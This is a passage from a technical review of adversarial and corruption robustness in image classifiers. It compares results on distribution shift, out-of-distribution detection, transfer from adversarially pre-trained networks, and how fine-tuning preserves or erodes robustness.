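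|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 | 43% | 52% |

Some shifts reduce robustness much more than the average shift does. For the CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity limit, adversarial accuracy fell by 30 points in fog, 32 under contrast changes and 38 on renditions of CIFAR-10 classes. A few training methods also have unexpectedly large losses under particular shifts. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9, and some networks trained with AutoAugment had the same problem to a lesser degree.

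Li and colleagues conclude that improving robustness on the original images brings diminishing returns under distribution shift, because the most robust networks lose the most adversarial accuracy. On average across both kinds of shift, their leading CIFAR-10 network falls from 70.7% to 40.1%, while a much weaker one falls from 43.3% to 25.0%. However, the two networks keep similar proportions of their original adversarial accuracy (57% and 58%), and the stronger one remains far ahead.

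For most dataset shifts, adversarial accuracy on the original pictures predicts adversarial accuracy on the shifted ones well, with r² above 0.9. Noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions fit the line less well. The estimated limits are less certain than the trend because they require extending the line well beyond any network tested, and a new training method could depart from it. The best CIFAR-10 network has an adversarial accuracy of about 71%.

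### What helps under both shift and attack

Extra training data helped most consistently. It raised adversarial accuracy under shift by more than the trend predicted from the gain on the original pictures. Real and generated pictures worked about equally well, except that real ones added more protection against unfamiliar attacks.

Augmentation within adversarial training also raised adversarial accuracy under both kinds of shift. Under dataset shift, however, most augmentations raised it less than the trend predicted from their robustness on the original pictures. TrivialAugment was the exception. This shortfall is a reason to test augmented networks directly on shifted pictures, but not to avoid augmentation, since absolute adversarial accuracy still improved.

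Some modified versions of adversarial training did unusually well against unfamiliar attacks. One of them, HE, ranked 70th among the CIFAR-10 networks on original pictures but third once shifts were included. Its accuracy under the six unfamiliar attacks was 46.2%, compared with 35.8% for the network that ranked first on original pictures. Under dataset shift, HE did worse than that network, with an adversarial accuracy of 32.4% against 44.4%.

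Training only for common corruptions does not protect a model against attacks on shifted images. CARD-Deck, a leading method for common corruptions, reached 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack but only 0.5% under attack. A ResNet-18 with standard PGD training reached 64.6% without an attack and 30.2% under attack. CARD-Deck uses a larger network, so training may not explain the whole difference, but the gap under attack is large enough to matter where attacks are likely.

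### Pictures outside the known classes

In all these tests, the correct answer is one of the classes the network was trained to recognize. A deployed network may also receive a picture of something outside those classes, such as an animal it has never learned, and should then flag the picture as unfamiliar. Accuracy does not measure this ability, and a method that improves either one may not improve the other.

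*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, a collection adapted from Gavrikov and Keuper's. Each detector scores how familiar a picture is, without further training of the network. Some use the highest class probability, while others compare the network's internal values with those for training pictures. The eight sets of unfamiliar pictures range from objects similar to ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

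The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen familiar picture a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Detection of unfamiliar pictures improved with clean accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the ordinary network, and then declined slightly. The upward trend comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, because those trained with larger radii were both less accurate and worse at detection. Above 76%, accuracy predicted detection very poorly (rank correlation −0.08), so higher accuracy did not reliably harm detection.

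Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and the modern TorchVision recipe make familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart, because they compress the network's internal values and narrow the range of its highest outputs. Performance fell most for detectors that depend on the size of particular internal values. Many of these had done well on the ordinary ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop them.

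Lower clean accuracy partly explains the poor detection after adversarial training, because a detector can mistake a misclassified familiar picture for an unfamiliar one. A detector based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified familiar pictures but 67.7% for misclassified ones. However, misclassification is not the whole explanation, because detection rose and then fell with accuracy for both groups. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many layers, had an AUROC of 89.7% for both groups.

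The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. A developer who changes the training method should therefore test the detector again. For networks with strong augmentation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors, such as GRAM, that use distances or statistics of internal values, because the performance of these detectors varies less with the training method.

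## Accuracy on a new data set after robust pre-training

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on the data set it uses, and *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms that this drop remains when the networks compared share an architecture. However, in 2020, two groups found that ResNets trained adversarially on ImageNet often reached higher accuracy than ordinary ResNets after being adapted to new data sets. The advantage is largest when the pre-trained weights stay fixed, the new pictures have low resolution or there are few labelled examples. The accuracies below are for clean pictures of the new task and don't measure how much robustness remains after adaptation.

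### Twelve classification tasks

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, one with layers twice as wide and one with layers four times as wide, on ImageNet. They trained them both normally and adversarially, with L2 radii from 0.01 to 5, and then adapted them to 12 data sets. For each data set, they used a grid search to choose the best network and training settings and, for the robust networks, the best radius. They then measured accuracy over ten fresh runs, so that the result would not depend on a lucky run during the search.

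| New data set | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
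| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

Robust pre-training raises accuracy by about five points on average with fixed features, but the two CIFAR sets account for more than half of the total gain. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is about 0.75 points. Eight data sets show gains of 0.5 to 3 points, while the differences on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets are below 0.2 points.

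Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with robustness. In the widest network, going from ordinary training to adversarial training with a radius of 0.01 raised fixed-feature accuracy from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food and from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. In the three narrower networks, the same change in training slightly lowered accuracy on Food and moved it by less than three points in either direction on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that radius, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one colour step. The ordinary version of the widest network may therefore have transferred poorly for some reason other than a lack of robustness.

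Comparing only ResNet-50 models avoids this problem. With the best radius for each data set, the robust version gains 15 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100 and two to five on Aircraft, Cars, Caltech-101 and Textures. On the other six data sets, it gains less than one point or nothing.

Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 as the starting point for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and instance segmentation, which traces each object's outline. The best robust network beat the ordinary one on every task. On PASCAL VOC detection, however, they compared the best of twelve robust networks with a single ordinary one. On the larger COCO data set, a slightly different ordinary ResNet-50 from the developers of the detection software scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust network.

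### Source accuracy, robustness and width

Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better, yet adversarially trained networks transfer well despite their lower accuracy. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, even though adversarial training increases robustness at the expense of accuracy. To test this, they adversarially trained six other architectures at a fixed radius of 3 and fully fine-tuned them. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1% and strongly predicted their CIFAR-10 accuracy (R² = 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary versions). The robust VGG16 was 17 points less accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet but reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary one.

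On Pets, all six robust networks were 2.7 to 17.8 points less accurate than their ordinary versions, so robustness at a fixed radius does not help on every task.

Width also seemed to matter. With fixed features on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 at normal, double and quadruple width scored 79.6%, 81.3% and 79.8% after ordinary training, but 94.8%, 95.1% and 95.5% after adversarial training at a radius of 3. Salman and colleagues conclude that robust networks keep improving with width while ordinary ones level off. The evidence that ordinary networks level off depends heavily on the suspect ordinary network.

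### How fine the distinguishing details are

The best radius varies greatly between data sets. Salman and colleagues suggest that it depends on how small the differences between classes are, and illustrate this with pictures that differ in a single pixel.

Suppose a data set has two classes, one of all-black pictures and one of pictures that are black except for a first pixel with the value 0.5. The L2 distance between the classes is 0.5. A network trained at a radius of 0.1 has learned to ignore only much smaller changes, so its features can still separate the classes. A network trained at a radius of 3 has learned to ignore changes six times as large as the difference between the classes. If it gives both kinds of picture the same features, a new output layer cannot separate them.

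Enlarging the pictures increases the distance between the classes. Copying pixels to make each picture seven times as wide and high turns the one pixel into a block of 49. The distance then grows to 0.5 × √49 = 3.5, which exceeds the radius of 3. CIFAR pictures are enlarged by roughly this much for an ImageNet network, which may be why a large radius works well for them.

Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking every data set to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it again. The table gives fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50 at three training radii, where 0 means ordinary training:

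| Data set | Original, 0 | Original, 0.5 | Original, 3 | Shrunk, 0 | Shrunk, 0.5 | Shrunk, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 46.5% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Textures | 68.1% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 44.1% | 43.8% |

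At the images' original resolution, pre-training with a perturbation radius of 3 lowers accuracy on Food, Pets and Textures by 6 to 9 points. When the images are shrunk, the same radius raises accuracy on all three, and the best radius for ResNet-50 is at least 1 on all 12 data sets.

The result fits the explanation, but it could have another cause. Shrinking the pictures also removes fine detail, which ordinary networks rely on more than robust ones do. The robust network may do better because losing that detail harms it less, whatever the distance between the classes. Either way, large gains on enlarged low-resolution pictures are a poor guide to the gains a developer would get with sharp photographs.

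### Few examples and short training

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) adapted four ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and three robust, to six new data sets. They varied the amount of new data from 100 pictures to the full training set. In the main comparison they updated the output layer and the last nine convolutional layers, a method between fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy first for the ordinary network, then for the robust one trained with an L2 radius of 3. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

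| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5% → 51.9% | 8.0% → 8.5% | 23.5% → 37.9% | 34.3% → 51.8% |
| 1,600 | 79.7% → 83.8% | 37.9% → 45.6% | 62.1% → 77.8% | 74.1% → 85.0% |
| 25,600 | 93.9% → 94.9% | 75.1% → 75.7% | 92.2% → 94.4% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| All | 95.4% → 95.9% | 78.5% → 79.2% | 95.3% → 96.0% | 98.1% → 98.4% |

The robust network helps most with small training sets and with digits and characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. When all the training data is used, it leads the other pre-trained network by less than one percentage point. Transfer may then be unnecessary, since a network trained from scratch reached 96.5% on SVHN and 99.0% on KMNIST, more than either pre-trained network.

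The robust network also learned faster. With 3,200 training pictures, it was already ahead on all six data sets after 11 of 150 passes through the data. However, all six consist of small pictures that Utrera and colleagues enlarged, so these results have the same limitation as the CIFAR results above.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* had reported the opposite in 2019, finding that an ImageNet network trained with an L-infinity limit on perturbations was less accurate than an ordinary one after transfer to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues explain the difference by their use of an L2 limit, which did better in their tests. The norm can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with an L-infinity radius of 4/255 reached 93.4% on CIFAR-10 with fixed features, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary network.

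### Comparison with stylised pictures and noise

Adversarial training generally takes more computation than data augmentation, but it led to better transfer in a comparison by Salman and colleagues. Their robust networks transferred better than networks trained on stylised ImageNet pictures, which lack the usual textures, on every data set considered. A general reduction in reliance on texture therefore does not seem to explain the robust networks' advantage.

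Stylisation does not represent other augmentations well. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures was far less accurate on clean ImageNet than one trained with AugMix. If source accuracy helps transfer, as Salman and colleagues argue, AugMix starts with a considerable advantage over stylised training. Salman and colleagues' comparison gives no reason to expect that adversarial pre-training would also beat AugMix, DeepAugment or a modern training recipe.

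Utrera and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gaussian noise. Pre-training with noise improved transfer over ordinary training, but adversarial training improved it more, even with a single attack step. To make the comparison fair, they limited both kinds of change to an L2 norm of 3. This limit puts noise at a disadvantage, because it allows a typical change of only about two colour steps in each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. The noise level that Rusak and colleagues found best for ImageNet-C was about 65 times as large. The experiment shows that the direction of a change matters when the size is equal, but not that adversarial pre-training beats well-tuned noise.

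### Why robust features might transfer

One proposed explanation for the better transfer is that robust features resemble those people use. Utrera and colleagues estimated which training image had most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. That image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. This result fits the explanation but does not show that more human-like features caused the better transfer.

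Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, offer a mathematical explanation for fixed-feature transfer. They study a linear network that learns from several two-class source tasks. In task t, an input is

x = yμₜ + noise

where the label y is +1 or −1. The vectors μₜ differ between tasks but all lie in one small subspace. Pre-training fits a weight vector β of length at most 1 to each task and combines these vectors to estimate the subspace. A new task then needs only a few examples, because the network has to learn only a direction within it.

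With their linear loss, adversarial training on one task amounts to choosing β to maximise

⟨β, μ̂ₜ⟩ − ε‖β‖

Here μ̂ₜ is the estimate of μₜ from the training data. For an L2 attack, the penalty uses the ordinary length of β. If ε = 2 and μ̂ₜ has length 1, the penalty outweighs any gain, so the best β is zero and the task drops out. If μ̂ₜ has length 5, the best β has length 1 and points in the direction of μ̂ₜ. Adversarial training thus discards tasks with weak signals, whose noisy estimates would make the shared subspace harder to find.

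For an L-infinity attack, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of β, which removes weak features instead of weak tasks. With ε = 0.1 and μ̂ₜ = (0.9, 0.05, −0.03), only the first feature remains. This helps when few features carry information. If about 10 of 10,000 features matter, the main error term in the bound becomes about ten times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors.

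Deng and colleagues show that adversarial training brings no gain when all tasks have equally strong signals and the informative features are not sparse, so the benefit depends on the data. It is also uncertain how closely the theory describes ImageNet training, in which one non-linear network learns a single task with 1,000 classes.

Their experiments do show a gain from adversarial training when source data are scarce. A ResNet-18 trained on a tenth of ImageNet reached 73.0% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 82.8% after adversarial training. Adding the rest of ImageNet with labels predicted by a network raised these scores to 78.8% and 87.8%, so combining the two methods gave higher accuracy than using either alone.

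*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a less favourable theoretical result for a different kind of transfer. It studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights, and finds that adversarial pre-training can lower their clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

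### Invariances that help and invariances that harm

A network is invariant to a transformation if its features stay the same when the input is transformed. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested which invariances help transfer. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and transformed the objects in 18 ways, such as rotation, blur and colour changes. They trained one network with the transformations that would occur in the new task and another with different ones, then refitted only the output layer.

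The networks did almost equally well on their original tasks, but the one with matching alterations transferred much better. On these artificial pictures, the match usually mattered more than the architecture or the number of training examples. On CIFAR pictures, the match mattered about as much as the architecture, but often less than the number of training examples.

Extra invariances did no harm as long as the new task did not need the information they removed. Networks trained on all the required alterations and several others still scored close to 100%, while those trained on only some of the required ones were less accurate.

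To see when invariance does harm, Speicher and colleagues pasted random objects onto CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a network to name only the CIFAR-10 class. The network learned to ignore the pasted objects. After they refitted its output layer to identify those objects instead, its accuracy was 15%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A network not trained on pasted objects reached 56%.

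The same principle can explain why Salman and colleagues' results vary with radius, since ignoring small pixel changes helps only until those changes include the details that separate two breeds of dog. Speicher and colleagues also found that the right invariances help less as full fine-tuning uses more data, which agrees with the shrinking gaps in the 2020 studies. They created invariances only through augmentation, so their results also suggest that a well-matched augmentation can improve transfer without adversarial search.

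### Vision transformers and large pre-trained encoders

For newer and larger networks, the advantage in clean accuracy is doubtful. Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies pictures from a new data set without further training by choosing the class name that best matches each picture. This is a harder test for robust features than refitting an output layer, because no layer is retrained to fit the changed features.

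Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared an ordinary CLIP vision transformer with versions that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also trained a new model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on about a billion web pictures. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on clean pictures, using the milder version of each fine-tuning method, TeCoA and FARE:

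| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.6% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 31.6% | 79.2% | 93.2% |
| TeCoA | 86.9% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 14.1% | 51.8% | 80.1% |
| FARE | 89.0% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 26.7% | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 95.1% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 40.3% | 77.0% | 92.1% |

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet lowered accuracy on all six data sets, including the CIFAR sets, on which robust ResNets had gained most. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also reports that robust CLIP models lost some clean accuracy across 13 data sets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit to ImageNet, which is far less varied than the web images CLIP was first trained on.

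ΔCLIP roughly keeps the accuracy of ordinary CLIP, but its gains are not clear evidence for robust pre-training because it is a larger model, trained on different data and with larger input images. Another ordinary CLIP model, trained on a different set of web images, scored 89.6% on Cars, so the training data may account for most of ΔCLIP's lead there.

Wang and colleagues also connected ΔCLIP to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. The picture encoder stayed frozen, so this is closer to fixed-feature transfer. On one standard set of questions, ΔCLIP scored 74.8% and an ordinary encoder with smaller input pictures scored 71.5%. In a separate evaluation, where the ordinary encoder also received pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, it scored 76.6% and ΔCLIP scored 75.9%. ΔCLIP's lead in the first comparison therefore probably came from the higher resolution.

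*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pre-trained networks, including several vision transformers, and six new data sets. Robust pre-training did best when fine-tuning was short or limited to the output layer, but its benefits were limited in larger networks. Because all fine-tuning in the study was adversarial and clean pictures were only one of five test conditions, its ranking may not hold for clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. None of these tests repeats Salman and colleagues' comparison using matched vision transformers, so they do not show whether robust pre-training would help such transformers when the new data set is small or its pictures are low-resolution.

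Robust encoders are better at judging visual similarity. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially trained CLIP encoders clearly beat ordinary ones at choosing which of two pictures looks more like a third, without training on that task. People judge such pictures largely by features that tiny pixel changes don't affect, so the invariance learned in adversarial training probably suits this task.

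## Robustness on a new data set after fine-tuning

A network can lose its robustness after transfer to a new data set even if it stays accurate on clean images. The loss depends largely on how much the transfer changes the pre-trained weights. Networks whose pre-trained weights are frozen keep much of their robustness. Full fine-tuning on clean images removes much of the resistance to corruptions and can remove nearly all of the resistance to adversarial attacks.

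### Corrupted pictures after transfer

Yamada and Otani adapted ImageNet networks to object detection on COCO, semantic segmentation on ADE20K and classification on CIFAR-10. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. ADE20K has 20,210 training images and 150 classes. Detection and segmentation systems have a pre-trained backbone and a task head, which turns the backbone's internal values into boxes or pixel labels.

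Three of the backbones were ResNet-50s. One had ordinary training, one was trained with ANT (the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues), and one was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The fourth backbone was a small Swin transformer with ordinary training. Swin is a vision transformer designed for tasks such as detection and segmentation, and the small version is about the size of ResNet-50 (28 million weights against 25 million).

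The table gives the relative drop in score, averaged over 15 types of corruption. For frozen backbones, Yamada and Otani report one figure per group of corruptions, so the averages here weight each group by the number of types it contains.

| Backbone | COCO, frozen | COCO, fully fine-tuned | ADE20K, frozen | ADE20K, fully fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 24.4% | 5.4% |
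| ANT | 23.9% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 18.2% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Swin transformer | 21.3% | 18.1% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

With frozen weights, DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the drop for every group of corruptions on both tasks. ANT helped mainly with noise, as expected from its training. On ADE20K it cut the drop under noise from 49.0% to 17.8% but left the drop in bad weather almost unchanged (25.6% compared with 25.7%). Freezing the backbone lowers clean scores, and Yamada and Otani give only relative drops for this setting. A frozen robust backbone may therefore still score lower on corrupted images than a fully fine-tuned ordinary one.

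Full fine-tuning shrank the lead of DeepAugment and AugMix over ordinary training from 11 points to less than 5 on COCO and from 11 to 3 on ADE20K. The robust backbone became less robust and the ordinary one more robust. On CIFAR-10 the lead disappeared and the ordinary ResNet-50 did best, but the differences there are under two points and Yamada and Otani do not report repeated runs.

Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture contributes more to transferable robustness than augmentation does, because fine-tuning can overwrite a network's weights but not its design. The Swin results on COCO and ADE20K fit this, but the comparison is not controlled, because they trained the transformer with its own published settings and the ResNets with the default settings of a software library. In a second chart in their paper, the Swin transformer's drop on ADE20K is 20.1%, which would leave it only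 1.3 points ahead of DeepAugment and AugMix. Pre-training data also matters. A larger Swin transformer dropped by 17.3% on ADE20K after pre-training on the usual ImageNet and by 13.0% after pre-training on a much larger version.

All these drops probably come from fairly mild damage to the images. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 17.3% of its ImageNet accuracy in this study, whereas Rusak and colleagues' figures for all five severity levels amount to a drop of 48%.

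### Adversarially trained backbones under corruption

Yamada and Otani also fully fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The next table adds the ordinary and augmented networks for comparison:

| ImageNet training | Drop on ImageNet | Drop on COCO | Drop on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 9.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% |
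| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.1 | 20.7% | 24.4% | 22.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 1 | 22.0% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 3 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 5 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |

All four adversarially trained networks have smaller drops than the ordinary network on both new tasks, and those trained with a radius of 1 or more match or slightly beat DeepAugment and AugMix. Yamada and Otani nevertheless conclude that adversarial pre-training does not help robustness to corruptions carry over, because the network that did best on corrupted ImageNet pictures (radius 0.1) had the largest drops of the four on the new tasks. That comparison shows only that the ranking of radii on ImageNet does not carry over.

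The set-ups on COCO match well enough for this comparison, because Yamada and Otani used the same detector, settings and learning rate for all the ResNet-50 backbones. The match is less certain for ADE20K, because they mention only the augmented weights when they describe the training.

A more serious problem is that clean scores on the new tasks also fell as the radius grew, and a lower clean score can by itself shrink the relative drop. On corrupted COCO pictures, the ordinary detector keeps 73.5% of its clean score and the one pre-trained at radius 5 keeps 79.2%. The robust detector therefore scores higher on these pictures only if its clean score is less than about 7% below the ordinary one's (0.735 ÷ 0.792 ≈ 0.93). At radius 0.1, the clean score can be just under 3% lower before the advantage disappears. Salman and colleagues found that the best robust backbone roughly matched ordinary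 ones in clean detection, so a higher score on corrupted pictures is plausible at some radius. The relative drops alone support neither a clear benefit nor Yamada and Otani's negative conclusion.

### Which layers carry adversarial robustness

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues studied resistance to attacks in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*. They began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 45.8% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255, and divided it into 17 blocks. They reset the last few blocks to random values and retrained only those blocks on ordinary images, repeating the experiment with more blocks each time.

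Adversarial accuracy rose slightly when only the output layer and the normalisation just before it were retrained, but fell suddenly when more blocks were retrained. A CIFAR-100 network showed the same pattern. The output layer therefore needs no adversarial training if the features it receives are robust.

This suggests that freezing those features should carry robustness to a new data set. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training only a new output layer, again on ordinary pictures:

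| Transfer | Attack radius | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | Adversarial | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | Ordinary | 72.8% | 0.1% |
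| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | Adversarial | 68.9% | 15.2% |

The robust ImageNet network had an adversarial accuracy of about 27% on ImageNet, so it kept most of that accuracy when transferred to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy after transfer is still far below what adversarial training on the new data can achieve. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start reached 53.1% under the same attack, and one trained on CIFAR-100 reached 29.5%.

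With very few labelled pictures per class, freezing the robust ImageNet network's features and training a new output layer gave higher clean and adversarial accuracy than adversarially fine-tuning the network. With more pictures per class, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher adversarial accuracy, but the frozen network was still more accurate on clean pictures.

Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the single output layer with a small network of several layers, which did not harm robustness. A version with five hidden layers on top of ordinary features seemed to raise accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-100 from 0% to 6.6%, but an attack with a different loss function brought it back to 0%. PGD had failed because the added layers fitted their training data so closely that the usual loss gave it almost no gradient to follow.

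### Fine-tuning that stays close to the robust features

Freezing limits how well a network can adapt. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let all the weights change but added a penalty for moving away from the robust features:

ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ‖z(x; θ) − z(x; θ*)‖₂

Here z is the output of the second-to-last layer, θ* stands for the robust pre-trained weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training runs in two stages. During the first half the program updates only the output layer, so that its random starting values do not disturb the features. During the second half it updates everything. All the training pictures are ordinary ones. These are the results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255:

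| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning with almost no penalty removed nearly all of the network's robustness. At λ = 0.005, the network was as robust as with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images.

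The method is awkward to combine with data augmentation. To save time, Shafahi and colleagues computed the robust features of each training picture once and stored them. Augmented copies had noticeably different features, so the stored values would have been wrong for them. A developer who wants both must run every augmented copy through the original network as well.

### Changes in robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

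Networks without adversarial training have weak resistance to very small attacks, and fine-tuning affects that too. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked this resistance while fine-tuning an ordinary vision transformer. They compared seven fine-tuning methods across 231 models, using PGD attacks with a radius of only 1/255.

On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most of the methods. Adversarial accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Some of the early rise is inevitable, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the network must learn to classify clean images before it can classify attacked ones. The later decline is more informative about robustness, because clean accuracy held up. Li and colleagues suggest that the network increasingly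 relied on features that predict the label well but change easily under attack. The decline was steeper for Caltech-256 and the bird-species and dog-breed data sets than for CIFAR-10.

Robustness also depended on the fine-tuning method. Li and colleagues summarised the best available combinations of clean and adversarial accuracy in one score, where higher is better. On CIFAR-10, BitFit, which trains only the constants added inside each layer, scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for training only the output layer. On bird species, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules into a frozen network, did best with 0.15, compared with 0.09 for full fine-tuning and 0.08 for training only the output layer. Training only the output layer did poorly here, unlike in Shafahi and colleagues' tests, probably because these pre-trained features had little or no adversarial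 robustness to preserve.

Accuracy under distribution shift did not show the same decline, so developers need to measure it separately. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of picture, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning averaged 73% and training only the output layer averaged 61%, so changing more of the weights helped with these shifts.

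Even fine-tuning on the original data set can reduce robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that when some units of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were pruned and the network was then fine-tuned, its robustness fell much faster than its clean accuracy.

### Robustness lost in the early layers

Corruption robustness can also fade before transfer. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues compared a network's internal values for clean and corrupted versions of the same images throughout ordinary training. In the early layers, the two sets were most similar near the start of training and gradually drifted apart.

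Two remedies improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C, which was 39.2% without them. Freezing the early layers partway through training raised it to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state and then changing them very slowly raised it to 43.1%.

The early layers may not need to learn robust features before they are frozen. Yang and colleagues froze these layers in a ResNet-18 at different points in training, and accuracy on corrupted images was slightly higher the earlier they froze them, even at the start, when the weights are still random. The benefit may therefore come from preventing these layers from fitting clean images too closely.

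The backbones kept some of this benefit on new tasks, at a small cost in clean scores:

| Task and system | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 37.6 → 37.0 | 17.5 → 17.9 |
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 39.8 → 37.9 | 19.9 → 24.3 |
| ADE20K, DeepLabV3+ | 42.1 → 41.0 | 21.3 → 22.0 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | 78.6 → 78.3 | 36.2 → 39.9 |

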